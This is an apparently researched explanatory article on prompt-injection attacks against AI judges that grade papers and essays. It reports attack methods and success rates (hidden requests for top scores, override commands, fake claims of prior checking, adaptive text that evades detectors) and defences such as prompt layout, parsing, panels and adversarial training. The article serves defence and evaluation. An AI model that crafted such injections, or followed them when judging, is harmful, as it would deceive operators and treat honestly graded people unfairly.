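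The judge templates differed too. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a reference paper for each score and told it to award that score only to better papers. The template in Sahoo and colleagues' study made rejection the default. Keuper told the model that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers, but gave it no examples for comparison. A judge with a firm standard may be harder to influence, though nobody has tested this by changing only the template.

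Keuper's request was also unusually well placed, because it opened the user's message, ahead of the paper, where the model could easily mistake it for the reviewer's own instruction. When the request is inside the paper, its position has no consistent effect. With GPT-5 mini, 62.7% of papers got an 8 when the request was on the first page, 59.2% when it was in the middle and 61.1% when it was on the last page. With Gemini 3 Flash, a request at the bottom raised 91% of the low scores, compared with 73% at the top and 58% in the middle. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, found practically no difference between the three positions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating the request made little difference in either study that tried it.

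Wording matters more, and its effect depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues tested four texts that authors had hidden in real papers, using 100 papers from ICLR 2025 and a scale of 1 to 10. A recommendation to accept the paper raised GPT-5's average score by 0.82 points. Adding a command to disregard earlier instructions reduced the gain to 0.20, probably because GPT-5 has learned to recognise such commands. With DeepSeek-Chat, adding the command increased the gain from 0.92 to 2.80. Keuper's request contained no such command, which may help explain why it worked so well on GPT-5 mini.

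The choice of papers affects how far scores can rise. Sahoo and colleagues used mostly rejected papers and blank templates with a strict judge, so scores had a lot of room to rise. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also set out to test rejected papers, but collected them from a public archive, and their scores were above the borderline for acceptance even without hidden text. The papers' authors had probably revised them after rejection and posted only the ones they still believed in. In Li, Xiong and colleagues' benchmark, the same request raised 92% of GPT-4o mini's low scores for ICLR 2023 but only 26% for ICLR 2025. The researchers don't explain the difference.

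The analysis is restricted to low scores, but some papers that score below 8 once would score higher on a second attempt even without hidden text. The benchmark has no repeated run without hidden text, so the number of such papers is unknown. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which scored nearly all papers below 8. It matters more for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored fewer than 7% of papers at any conference that low.

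In some tests, the model may not have received the hidden text. Bonifazi and colleagues gave the models PDF files, and Keuper found that Google's Gemini web service didn't pick up white or tiny text, apparently because it read pages as images. If Gemini 2.0 Flash also missed the hidden text, its apparent resistance isn't evidence of how it would respond to a request it had read.

### Asking for a number

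Requests that name a score are often more effective than general requests for praise. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini never gave a 10 when the paper had no hidden text or when the hidden text made only a general request for praise. When the hidden text asked for 10 out of 10, GPT-5 mini gave that score in 30% of cases, and the older GPT-4o mini gave it in nearly 57%. A hidden request to mention only one weakness also succeeded in 30% of cases with GPT-5 mini, and in up to 81% with GPT-4o mini.

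Li, Xiong and colleagues compared five request wordings on Gemini 3 Flash. A request for 10 out of 10 raised every low score to at least 8, while a request not to highlight negatives raised only 37% of the low scores. The first request also asked for a detailed positive review, so asking for a 10 may not explain the whole effect.

The written reviews changed much less than the scores. When the request was for 10 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash listed fewer weaknesses for only 28% of the papers, the smallest share for any of the five wordings. Many papers must therefore have received a high score alongside as many criticisms as before. A person reading the whole review could notice the mismatch, but a program that extracts only the score would not.

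Of the four texts that Zhou and colleagues tested, the most effective on GPT-5 was an outline for the whole review. It was written in the style of reviewing guidelines and listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. This raised the average score from 5.73 to 6.97, a gain of 1.24 points. (The study gives the gain as 1.60 in one passage, which doesn't match these averages.) The outline was by far the longest text and contained an open request for enthusiasm, so its format may not be what made it work. Still, a judge that ignores a crude command can evidently follow an instruction that looks like part of the reviewing task.

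All these figures come from experiments, and the newest models tested date from spring 2026. Some evidence from real reviewing comes from conferences that have hidden prompts in submissions to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that this caught hundreds of reviewers at ICML 2026, according to Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair. Models that reviewers actually used must therefore have followed the hidden instructions. However, these prompts only have to leave a recognisable trace in the review, and a model that follows such an instruction might still not follow one to change a score.

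## Defences: prompt layout, parsing, panels and training

Hidden text is the easiest of these attacks to block, because the operator can remove it before it reaches the judge. Zhou and colleagues point out that turning each page of a PDF into an image first would remove white text. This should also defeat altered fonts, since the image contains the words that a person would read. It does not stop an instruction that a pupil writes openly in an essay, so the operator also needs defences in the prompt, the parser and the judge itself.

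### Where the submission goes in the prompt

A chat model's prompt can contain system messages from the operator, messages from the user, and tool messages, which carry the output of a program the model has called, such as a web search. OpenAI's published specification ranks system messages above user messages and gives tool messages "no authority". An operator might therefore put the essay in a tool message, where the model should be least likely to follow any instructions it contains.

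David Gros and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI tested this idea in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) and expected it to work. They call their prompt layout tool wrapping. Although the judge never calls a tool, the prompt contains an invented record of a call to a function that fetches the submission, followed by the submission as the function's result.

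The study compared five layouts on seven judges. The first put everything in one user message. The second moved the judging instructions to a system message, and the third also wrapped the submission in a mock tool result. The last two repeated the second and third with an added warning that the submission may be adversarial and that the judge should treat it only as text to evaluate.

The three tasks had different criteria for a successful attack. On GSM8K, the judge had to accept the answer as correct. On MT-Bench, it had to give a score of 5 or higher out of 10. On Arena-Hard, the attacker's text had to win outright against a real answer by OpenAI's o3-mini.

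Three other language models wrote the attacks. In each run, the attacking model proposed a text, which a program submitted as the answer to 20 questions. The attacker then received the success rate and a few of the judge's replies and tried again, for a total of seven turns. Gros and Gleave did six runs with each attacking model for every combination of judge, task and layout. They then tested the best text from each run on 60 new questions. The same text had to work on every question, so it couldn't contain a real answer.

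The table gives the average success rate on GSM8K, in percent.

| Judge | One user message | System and user messages | Tool wrapping | System and user, with warning | Tool wrapping, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
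| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50 | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

Tool wrapping tended to make the judges easier to attack. Gros and Gleave compared a tool-wrapped layout with an ordinary one 60 times across the three tasks. Attack success was clearly higher with tool wrapping in 29 comparisons and clearly lower in one (Gemma on GSM8K with the warning). The other 30 were inconclusive, partly because some runs produced a very strong attack and others produced none that worked.

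The warning helped some judges much more. In the ordinary layout, it cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2%, but with tool wrapping the rate stayed at 63%. Over all tasks, adding the warning clearly lowered attack success in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly raised it in 3, all on MT-Bench with tool wrapping. The warning adds only a few sentences to each prompt, and every judge still marked all the honest GSM8K test answers correctly. Tool wrapping, however, roughly doubled the rate at which Qwen3 8B preferred the weaker of two honest answers on Arena-Hard.

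Successful attacks on GSM8K usually repeated the verdict line that the judge was supposed to write, then either claimed that a program had already checked the answer or posed as an authority giving orders. Gros and Gleave suspect that a claim of prior checking is more believable in a tool result because tool results, such as the output of a calculation, are so often reliable in training. This would explain why the warning failed for GPT-5.4 only with tool wrapping, but they didn't compare attacks with and without such claims.

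Letting the judge reason first also helped. When the GSM8K attacks were replayed on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning set to medium, their success rate fell from 75% to 25% in the ordinary layout and from 65% to 11% with the warning. The attackers had prepared these texts for the judge without reasoning, so attacks written for the reasoning judge might succeed more often.

Another layout defence, spotlighting, marks the whole submission so the model can distinguish it from the operator's text. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that spotlighting's inventors cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can forge it. To prevent this, a school could generate a new random marker for every essay. On this evidence, the best starting point is an ordinary layout with the instructions and a warning in the system message. But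 Sonnet and Gemma had lower rates on GSM8K with tool wrapping and a warning, so operators should test the layout on their own judge.

### Reading the verdict

A parser that records the first bracketed number it finds can let an attack succeed even when the judge rejects it. Suppose a pupil's essay contains a request for a 5, the top mark, in double brackets. If the judge points out the request, quotes it with the brackets included, and then gives the essay a 2, the parser still records a 5.

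The standard MT-Bench parser works this way, so Gros and Gleave repeated the whole MT-Bench search with a parser that takes the last bracketed number, and told the attackers about the change. The results below are average success rates in percent.

| Judge | One user message, first match | One user message, last match | Tool wrapping, first match | Tool wrapping, last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
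| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 1 | 82 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 56 | 8 | 60 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 67 | 1 | 66 | 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 | 33 | 96 | 95 |

Sonnet had looked like one of the weakest judges, but nearly all of its apparent weakness in the first layout came from a few characters of parsing code. No other change in the study did so much for so little effort. The old parser had also obscured the effect of tool wrapping, which clearly raised attack success in 11 of 18 comparisons under the new parser.

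Taking the last match isn't completely safe either, because a judge may give its 2 and then quote the essay's demand. A reply with a separate field for only the verdict is better, because the parser never has to search the judge's prose for a number.

Replies that the parser can't read also distort the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote the word "rating" inside the brackets, which the MT-Bench parser didn't accept. On honest answers, that parser could read between 32% and 72% of Haiku's replies, depending on the layout, while a more flexible parser read 96% to 100%. The missing replies weren't a random sample. With the MT-Bench parser, tool wrapping seemed to raise Haiku's average score by 0.92 points over the ordinary layout without a warning, from 6.86 to 7.78, but with the flexible parser the difference was only 0.27 points.

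Attack rates suffer too, because Gros and Gleave's main measure counts an unreadable reply as a failed attack. They left Haiku's MT-Bench results out of their comparisons for this reason. If k of n attacks succeed and m replies are unreadable, the true success rate R can lie anywhere in the range

k/n ≤ R ≤ (k + m)/n

With 40 successes, 10 failures and 50 unreadable replies, the success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Reporting only the 40% would make the judge look much safer than the evidence supports.

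Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gives a good example of how to report parsing failures. The judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled other models' answers as safe or unsafe and was told to reply in JSON, but no schema enforced the format. A parser took the first passage in curly brackets and, if that failed, searched the reply for one of the permitted labels. Any reply that was still unreadable was labelled "unknown" and counted as unsafe. Broadwater reports that this happened in 0 of 72,620 cases, which shows that the rule for unknowns had no effect. The parser would be risky with hostile submissions, because the first passage in curly brackets might be one that the judge had copied from the answer it was judging.

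The school should therefore use an enforced schema with one verdict field that includes an option to abstain, and calculate any total in its own code. It should record unreadable replies as missing and publish how many there were with any average.

### Scores or comparisons

Arena-Hard, the only pairwise task in Gros and Gleave's study, was the hardest to attack. Without tool wrapping, the average attack success rate was at most 9% for six of the seven judges and at most 19% for Qwen3 8B. Gros and Gleave suggest that pairwise comparison naturally defends against a fixed attack text, because an attacker who doesn't know whether the submission will be A or B has to guess which label to demand.

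When the attacker's text always went in slot B and the attacker was told so, the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 mini rose from 3% to 42% in the ordinary layout with the warning. On GPT-5.4 it stayed at zero. Randomizing the slots therefore helps protect at least some judges.

The three tasks can't show which format is safest because their success thresholds differ so much. A text with no answer needed only a 5 out of 10 to succeed on MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard it had to beat a competent answer. A pupil who adds an attack to a mediocre essay is in a better position than one who submits a text with no answer.

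An older experiment compared the formats more directly. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched an English word list for short phrases that would improve a judge's assessment of any text. To build each phrase, they tried every word at the end of some sample texts, kept the one that helped most, and then looked for the next. They ran separate searches for a judge that scored texts and a judge that compared them, both using FlanT5-xl, a small three-billion-parameter model.

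Under absolute scoring, adding a four-word phrase to a text raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue replies. In comparisons, the most effective four-word phrase raised the average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the rankings showed the same difference. Almost any text with the phrase ranked first under absolute scoring, while in comparisons it rose much less.

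Raina and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that an attack on an absolute score only has to find an odd phrase that makes the model give a high number, while an attack on a comparison needs a phrase that works against every text the judge might see beside it. They also found that the scoring attacks often carried over to larger models, including GPT-3.5. They didn't try to transfer the comparison attacks.

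Other results are evidence against using comparison as a defence. The null model that topped AlpacaEval won pairwise comparisons, and Tripathi and colleagues found pairwise verdicts easier to sway with irrelevant features. Comparison also introduces slot bias and requires many more calls. Comparing every pair of N essays in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls, so a class of 30 needs 870 calls, rather than the 30 needed to score each essay once.

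The newest judges differ widely in how easily a note inside an answer can sway them, even when they make the same kind of comparison. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took pairs in which the judge had correctly chosen the better answer and added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the worse one. The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, 2.3% for both GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

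Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer, the strictest possible format. Yet the note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of these models and between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. Replacing the comparison with a list of yes-or-no questions about each answer separately made eight of these nine harder to manipulate. This is the opposite of what Raina and colleagues' result would predict, perhaps because a note that asks for a preference is less effective when the question is whether the final answer is correct.

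These notes were fixed texts, so the low rates don't show how well the best judges would resist an attacker who keeps trying. Still, a school with a small open judge would probably gain more from a stronger model than from switching to comparisons.

### Detecting attacks before scoring

A detector checks the submission for manipulation, so the operator can remove the manipulative text or send the case to a person. Zhou and colleagues tested several versions on 100 papers with hidden text, using DeepSeek-Chat as the reviewer. The reviewer's average rating was 7.06 without hidden text and 10.00 with it. The last two columns of the table count papers whose rating ended up more than 1.5 points above or below their rating without an attack.

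| Defence | Attacks detected | Average rating | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt detects and scores | 99 | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Separate detector, then scoring | 88 | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Separate detector with a reviewer's role | 97 | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |
| One prompt, against an adaptive attack | 24 | 8.11 | 30 | 1 |

The average rating of 7.27 in the first row looks almost normal, but it combines 25 papers that still benefited from the attack with 17 that the reviewer seems to have marked down because of it. A separate detector avoids both problems by removing the hidden text before the reviewer scores the paper. This takes one more model call per paper. Telling the detector that it was reviewing a paper raised its detection rate from 88% to 97%.

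The high detection rates partly reflect an easy test. The combined defence's instructions listed phrases to look for, several of them from texts that authors had hidden in real papers, including the text from which Zhou and colleagues developed their strongest attacks. For the adaptive attack, they asked a model to write new text for each paper that would avoid detection. The defence caught only 24 of these, although the model had just one attempt per paper. Nine of the undetected papers got a perfect 10. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack against the separate detector, so it is unknown how much of the detector's advantage would remain.

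Every paper in the test contained hidden text, which leaves the rate of false alarms unknown. That rate decides whether a detector is practical, as the results for another method show. Raina and colleagues tried to detect their four-word phrases by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. Their best result had a precision of 78.5% (the share of flagged texts that really contained an attack) and a recall of 85.1% (the share of attacks that the detector flagged). Half of the texts in the test contained an attack. With equal numbers of both kinds, precision p and recall r imply a false alarm rate of

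f = r(1 − p)/p

which is 0.851 × 0.215/0.785, or about 23%. If 10 pupils in 1,000 attacked the school's judge, this detector would catch eight or nine of them and accuse about 230 honest pupils. A stricter threshold would accuse fewer and miss more.

Simple filters take little compute but are easy to get around. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) combined a perplexity check, a list of forbidden phrases and a trained classifier, and between 18.5% and 42.1% of attacks still got through, depending on the type. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) found that keyword filters do much worse when a passage just repeats the words of a search query, since that looks like ordinary content. It also tested PromptArmor, which asks a language model to remove injected text. When a passage contained no clear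 injection, PromptArmor sometimes deleted or changed legitimate sentences, so a judge would be scoring a different text from the one submitted.

Most detectors also assume that an attack is an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* notes that one of them, DataSentinel, plants an instruction of its own and flags any text that stops the model from following it. A false statement, such as a claim that an examiner has already approved the essay, contains no instruction, so these detectors don't flag it. It is less clear whether such claims work. The same source cites an experiment in which comments claiming that code had passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Gros and Gleave's attackers succeeded with claims of prior checking, but they combined these claims with a copy of the verdict line.

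A detector's effect depends as much on how flagged papers are handled as on the detector itself. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, on attacked papers and gave every flagged paper the lowest possible rating. The system then accepted only 10.6% of the papers that deserved rejection, but it rejected 88.1% of those that deserved acceptance. Xin and colleagues conclude that the detector can't distinguish injections from legitimate text. But all of these papers did contain an injection, so most of the damage came from the decision to reject whatever the detector flagged. The conference's rules, not a classifier, should determine whether a good paper with a hidden request deserves rejection.

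### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority verdict or the median score of several judges. If each of five judges independently gives way to an attack with probability p, the attack wins a majority with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.3 this is about 16%, but for p = 0.7 it is about 84%. A panel is therefore more accurate than a single judge if its judges are usually right, but less accurate if they are usually wrong. The calculation holds only if the judges fail independently.

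Maloyan and Namiot tested panels against four types of attack, counting an attack as successful if it changed the verdict or shifted the score by at least two points. Attacks succeeded against single judges in up to 73.8% of cases, against panels of five different models in 15.3% to 26.8%, and against panels of seven in 10.2% to 19.3%. Panels of different models also resisted attacks better than panels of similar ones.

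It is plausible that panels resist attacks better than single judges, but the size of the improvement is hard to explain. The simplest attack succeeded against the five individual judges in 57.5%, 66.7%, 60.1%, 32.4% and 29.8% of cases. If these five voted independently, the attack would succeed against a majority about 49% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot report 18.7% for a five-model panel. Using the median score may account for part of the gap, since the median can rise by less than two points even when three judges' scores rise by more. Maloyan and Namiot also report results for panels of seven but name only five judges, so it is unclear which models were on the panels. The judges included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old.

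Several opinions from one model offer much less protection. Xin and colleagues studied DeepReviewer-14B, a reviewing system that simulates four reviewers. In 140 papers they examined closely, the average standard deviation of the four ratings was 0.88 without an attack and 0.09 with one. In more than half of the attacked papers, all four reviewers gave the same rating, usually a 6, the lowest that led to acceptance. The four written reviews still differed from one another as much as they did without an attack. An operator who already runs a panel could therefore use its existing scores to look for unusually close agreement as a sign of a possible attack. This would only be a hint, because judges also agree about papers that are plainly good or bad.

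Running five judges costs about five times as much as running one. A school may spend less by using a second model from another developer only for essays near the pass mark, with a person deciding when the two models disagree.

### Training the judge to resist

The most resource-intensive defence is to train the judge. The judge that learned to reject empty solution openings showed that training on known attacks can work very well against similar ones. But attackers can change their methods, so Xin and colleagues trained an attacker and a judge against each other.

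In each round, a small Qwen model first learned to write 8 to 12 sentences to insert into a paper. Its reward was the rise in the judge's rating,

r = s_attacked − s_clean

The judge, DeepReviewer-14B, then reviewed each paper with and without the inserted text. The researchers trained it to prefer its own review of the clean paper when it was given the attacked one. With y⁺ for the review of the clean paper, y⁻ for the review of the attacked paper and x for the attacked paper, the training minimised

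L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the judge in training, π₀ is the judge at the start of the round, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the honest review becomes more likely and the manipulated one less likely. Since the target is the judge's earlier judgement, the method can't correct a judge that already scored too generously.

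After three rounds on 500 papers from NeurIPS 2024, they tested the judge on papers from ICLR 2024. The table shows how often the judge accepted papers that the conference had rejected, and how often it rejected papers that the conference had accepted.

| Judge | Hidden text | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| Original | Yes | 48.3% | 25.9% |
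| Trained for one round | Yes | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Trained for three rounds | No | 29.5% | 36.7% |
| Trained for three rounds | Yes | 38.2% | 33.7% |

The attack raised wrongful acceptances by about 18 percentage points for the original judge and by about 9 for the fully trained one, so training removed about half of the effect. Most of that reduction came from the first round of training, and the next two rounds lowered wrongful acceptances by only another 2.3 points. Adding a warning to the original judge's system prompt, which takes almost no work, lowered its wrongful acceptance rate to 43.6%.

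Xin and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of papers. Under attack from hidden text, the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings was 0.343 after one round of training and 0.409 after three. On papers without hidden text, the fully trained judge's correlation was slightly lower, at 0.391. There is no reason to expect an attack to improve a judge's ranking, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

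The attack still changed between 17% and 30% of the trained judge's decisions, depending on the quality of the paper. Papers just below the threshold were the most affected, and their authors have the most to gain from cheating.

The training ran on eight H100 processors and took about 14 GPU-hours per round for the attacker and about two hours for the judge. A conference can afford that, but the training requires access to the model's weights, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't provide. When Xin and colleagues tried their attacker's texts on two of these commercial models, the rate of wrongful acceptances rose from 19.9% to 84.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7% to 51.6% on GPT-5.4. Operators who use such a model have to rely on the other defences, and those who train an open judge have to repeat the training when they switch to a better base model.

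## Testing a judge before relying on it

The peer-review experiments often changed the wording and format of the hidden text together, so they can't show how much of a higher score came from the format. An operator can measure this on their own judge by changing the wording and format separately. The operator's own scale and schema also need testing, since they can bias scores even without an attack.

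### Five versions of each essay

To test for manipulation, the school gives the judge five versions, or arms, of every essay. One is the clean essay. The other four each contain two short inserted passages, always in the same place and of the same total length. One passage is either a plain request for the top mark or neutral text. The other is either a copy of the school's marking form with no score filled in or neutral text. The score is left blank because a completed form would also act as a request for a particular mark, which would mix the two effects.

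Suppose a judge marks 100 weak essays from 1 to 10, with these invented results.

| Arm | Inserted text | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 4.1 |
| Neutral | Two neutral passages | 4.2 |
| Request | Request for the top mark, neutral passage | 4.6 |
| Format | Blank marking form, neutral passage | 4.3 |
| Both | Request and blank marking form | 6.9 |

Compared with neutral text, the request adds 0.4 points and the blank form adds 0.1. If these effects simply added up, the two together would give a mean of 4.7. The actual mean is 2.2 points higher. This excess is the interaction, the amount by which the form strengthens the request:

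(6.9 − 4.6) − (4.3 − 4.2) = 2.2

The form therefore accounts for up to 2.3 of the 2.7 points that the full attack gains over neutral text, so removing copied headings and form fields from submissions would be a sensible first defence. If the request had added 2.5 points without the form, it would make more sense for the school to try a warning in the system message first.

The essays need to be weak because a high starting score can hide an interaction. If the request alone raised the mean to 9.5, the form could add at most half a point. The school should also count how many essays cross the pass mark, since a mean rise of 2.7 could come from smaller gains on every essay or larger gains on a few. These separate figures are more useful here than a combined measure such as Sahoo and colleagues' WAVS.

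If the judge marks answers right or wrong, the school can limit its count to reversals of correct verdicts, as Subramanian did, to exclude mistakes the judge would have made anyway.

### Neutral text as the baseline

Any inserted text makes an essay longer and interrupts it, which could change the mark regardless of the text's content. In the example, comparing the form with the clean essay would raise the form's apparent effect from 0.1 to 0.2 points.

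An experiment in *Extended to Reality* (2026) shows how a baseline without text can mislead. GPT-4o mini rated the plausibility of images of objects, some of which carried text. The ratings were higher with an injected instruction than with no text, but neutral text of the same length produced nearly the same ratings. Without the neutral text for comparison, the increase might have been attributed to the instruction.

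The effect of neutral text is hard to predict. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an automated scoring system for written answers lowered scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation when an answer was repeated. Adding a paraphrase of the question's scenario made answers 77% longer but left scores almost unchanged. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels on two answers from the same model shifted most judges' verdicts towards one side.

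Text can also look neutral without being so. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model pad scientific sentences with phrases such as "as is well known". The phrases were meant as filler, but they imply support that the evidence may not provide. For 31 of 46 padded sentences, most of the human readers thought the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the number to 5 of 46. The school should therefore ask a few teachers whether the passages it considers neutral would affect their marks.

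### The same essays in every arm

If each arm contained different essays, a higher mean might only show that one arm had better essays. Using the same essays removes this difference and makes small effects easier to detect. With n essays per arm, a standard deviation of σ in the marks and a correlation of ρ between an essay's marks in two arms, the standard error of the difference between the arms' means is

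√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n)

For 100 essays with σ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the standard error is 0.09 points. If each arm uses different essays, ρ is zero and the standard error is 0.28. The request's effect of 0.4 points would be clear with the same essays in both arms but could easily be chance with different ones. The form's own effect of 0.1 points would be uncertain either way.

The inserted text must also stay in the same position. Li, Xiong and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Flash that position can considerably change the effect of a request.

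The judge may also give different marks to the same text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, sent the same 100 cases per condition to several safety judges. They compared the effect of each attack with how often the judge changed its answer when given the same clean case again. The school can measure how often this happens by running the clean arm twice.

If the school tests several requests or forms on each essay, it shouldn't treat every result as independent. Chen and colleagues calculate their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole items at random, each with all its edited versions. Otherwise, an essay with ten versions would count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

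### Testing the operator's own choices

The second test needs essays with reliable human marks, perhaps 200 that at least two teachers have marked independently. The school could combine two scales (1 to 5 and 0 to 100), two field orders (reasons first and score first) and a schema with or without a "cannot rate" option, which gives eight designs and 1,600 judge calls. Such checks are rare in language-generation research, where fewer than 8% of studies using a judge model explicitly validated it against human judgment, according to an analysis cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff.

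After converting all marks to one scale, the school should calculate both the signed error and the mean absolute error. With jᵢ for the judge's mark on essay i and hᵢ for the teachers' average, these are

signed error = (1/n) Σ(jᵢ − hᵢ)  and  mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ|jᵢ − hᵢ|

Suppose three essays deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4. A judge that gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5 correlates perfectly with the teachers' marks, but its average signed error is +1. If the pass mark is 3, it passes an essay that should fail. A judge that gives them a 1, a 3 and a 5 has an average signed error of zero although two of its marks are wrong, so the school also needs to measure the absolute error.

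Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report the switch rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when one design choice changes. Two equally accurate designs can still give failing grades to different pupils. If the school must rank essays, it should also compare the designs' tie probability, which Gondara and colleagues used to measure resolution. Reasoning effort may matter less, at least for reasoning models. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, reducing it from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

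Each comparison should change only one thing. To test field order, Zhang, Li and colleagues changed only the order of the verdict and the explanation. For a test without explanations, they kept an empty explanation field so that the record had the same structure. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the Arena-Hard benchmark with fixed answers and different judge setups, but its prompt for a bare verdict also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors, so any of these changes could explain a difference.

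Field order needs testing on the school's own model because the effect of asking for written reasons varies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

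A judge that abstains on difficult essays will look more accurate on the rest, so the school should compare the schemas with and without an abstain option on essays that received a mark under both. It should also include some illegible or off-topic essays, for which "cannot rate" is the right answer, and count how often the judge gives that answer. It should count the judge's unreadable replies separately.

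If the school uses the same 200 essays to choose the best of eight designs and to report its errors, the winner will look better than it is. The school can avoid this by choosing the design on half of the essays and reporting its errors on the other half.

A judge can agree well with human labels by relying on surface features such as length and punctuation. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer from such features. On MT-Bench, one of these programs matched 67.4% of human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A school should check how well essay length alone predicts its teachers' marks. If length predicts them almost as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement with teachers is weak evidence that its scores reflect the quality of the argument.

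### Whether the judge detects real changes in quality

A judge that gives every essay a 4 would pass the five-arm test perfectly, because no inserted text could change its mark. Chen and colleagues therefore test two properties together. With S for invariance and R for sensitivity,

S = P(verdict stays the same | the edit doesn't change quality)

R = P(verdict changes | the edit changes quality)

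A valid judge needs both a high S and a high R. A judge that always gives a 4 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless judges 0.5.

In the experiment, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits made a claim too broad, such as by changing "some" to "all", or too certain, such as by removing "may". The harmless edits changed the formatting, style or word order. Three people independently decided whether each edit had changed what the sentence claimed, without knowing which version was the original. Any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

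The judges gave graded answers, and the researchers set each judge's threshold for a changed verdict so that at least 90% of harmless edits had no effect. At these thresholds, invariance averaged 0.945, but sensitivity averaged only 0.319. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0% of removed hedges.

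These were small edits to single sentences, and lower thresholds would have caught more of them but also more harmless edits. The results show that a judge can be very stable and still miss changes that people notice, but they don't mean that a judge will miss two thirds of the faults in an essay.

The school can add this check with little extra work. Teachers could take 50 good essays, remove the main evidence from each or insert a contradiction, and confirm that the edited version deserves a lower mark. The judge should then mark the edited version lower than the original. The direction of the change matters because R, as defined, would also count a rise as a detected change.

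### What zero successes prove

Suppose the school tries an attack on 100 essays and none gets a higher mark. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100, this gives 2.95%. The limit is approximately 3/n, so the school would need about 1,000 clean trials to bring it down to 0.3%.

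Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate margins of error, fails here because it draws new samples from the observed results. Samples drawn from 100 failures always contain 100 failures, so the range for the success rate is 0% to 0%. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show the same problem with a rate of 100% in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. In one of their tests, all 192 successful attacks on a model escaped a safeguard. Bootstrapping gave a range of 100% to 100% for the escape rate, but the exact calculation gave 98.1% to 100%.

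The 3% limit also assumes that the trials are independent. Five similar attacks on each of 20 essays make 100 trials, but if the result depends mostly on the essay, they are closer to 20 independent trials, for which the limit is 14%.

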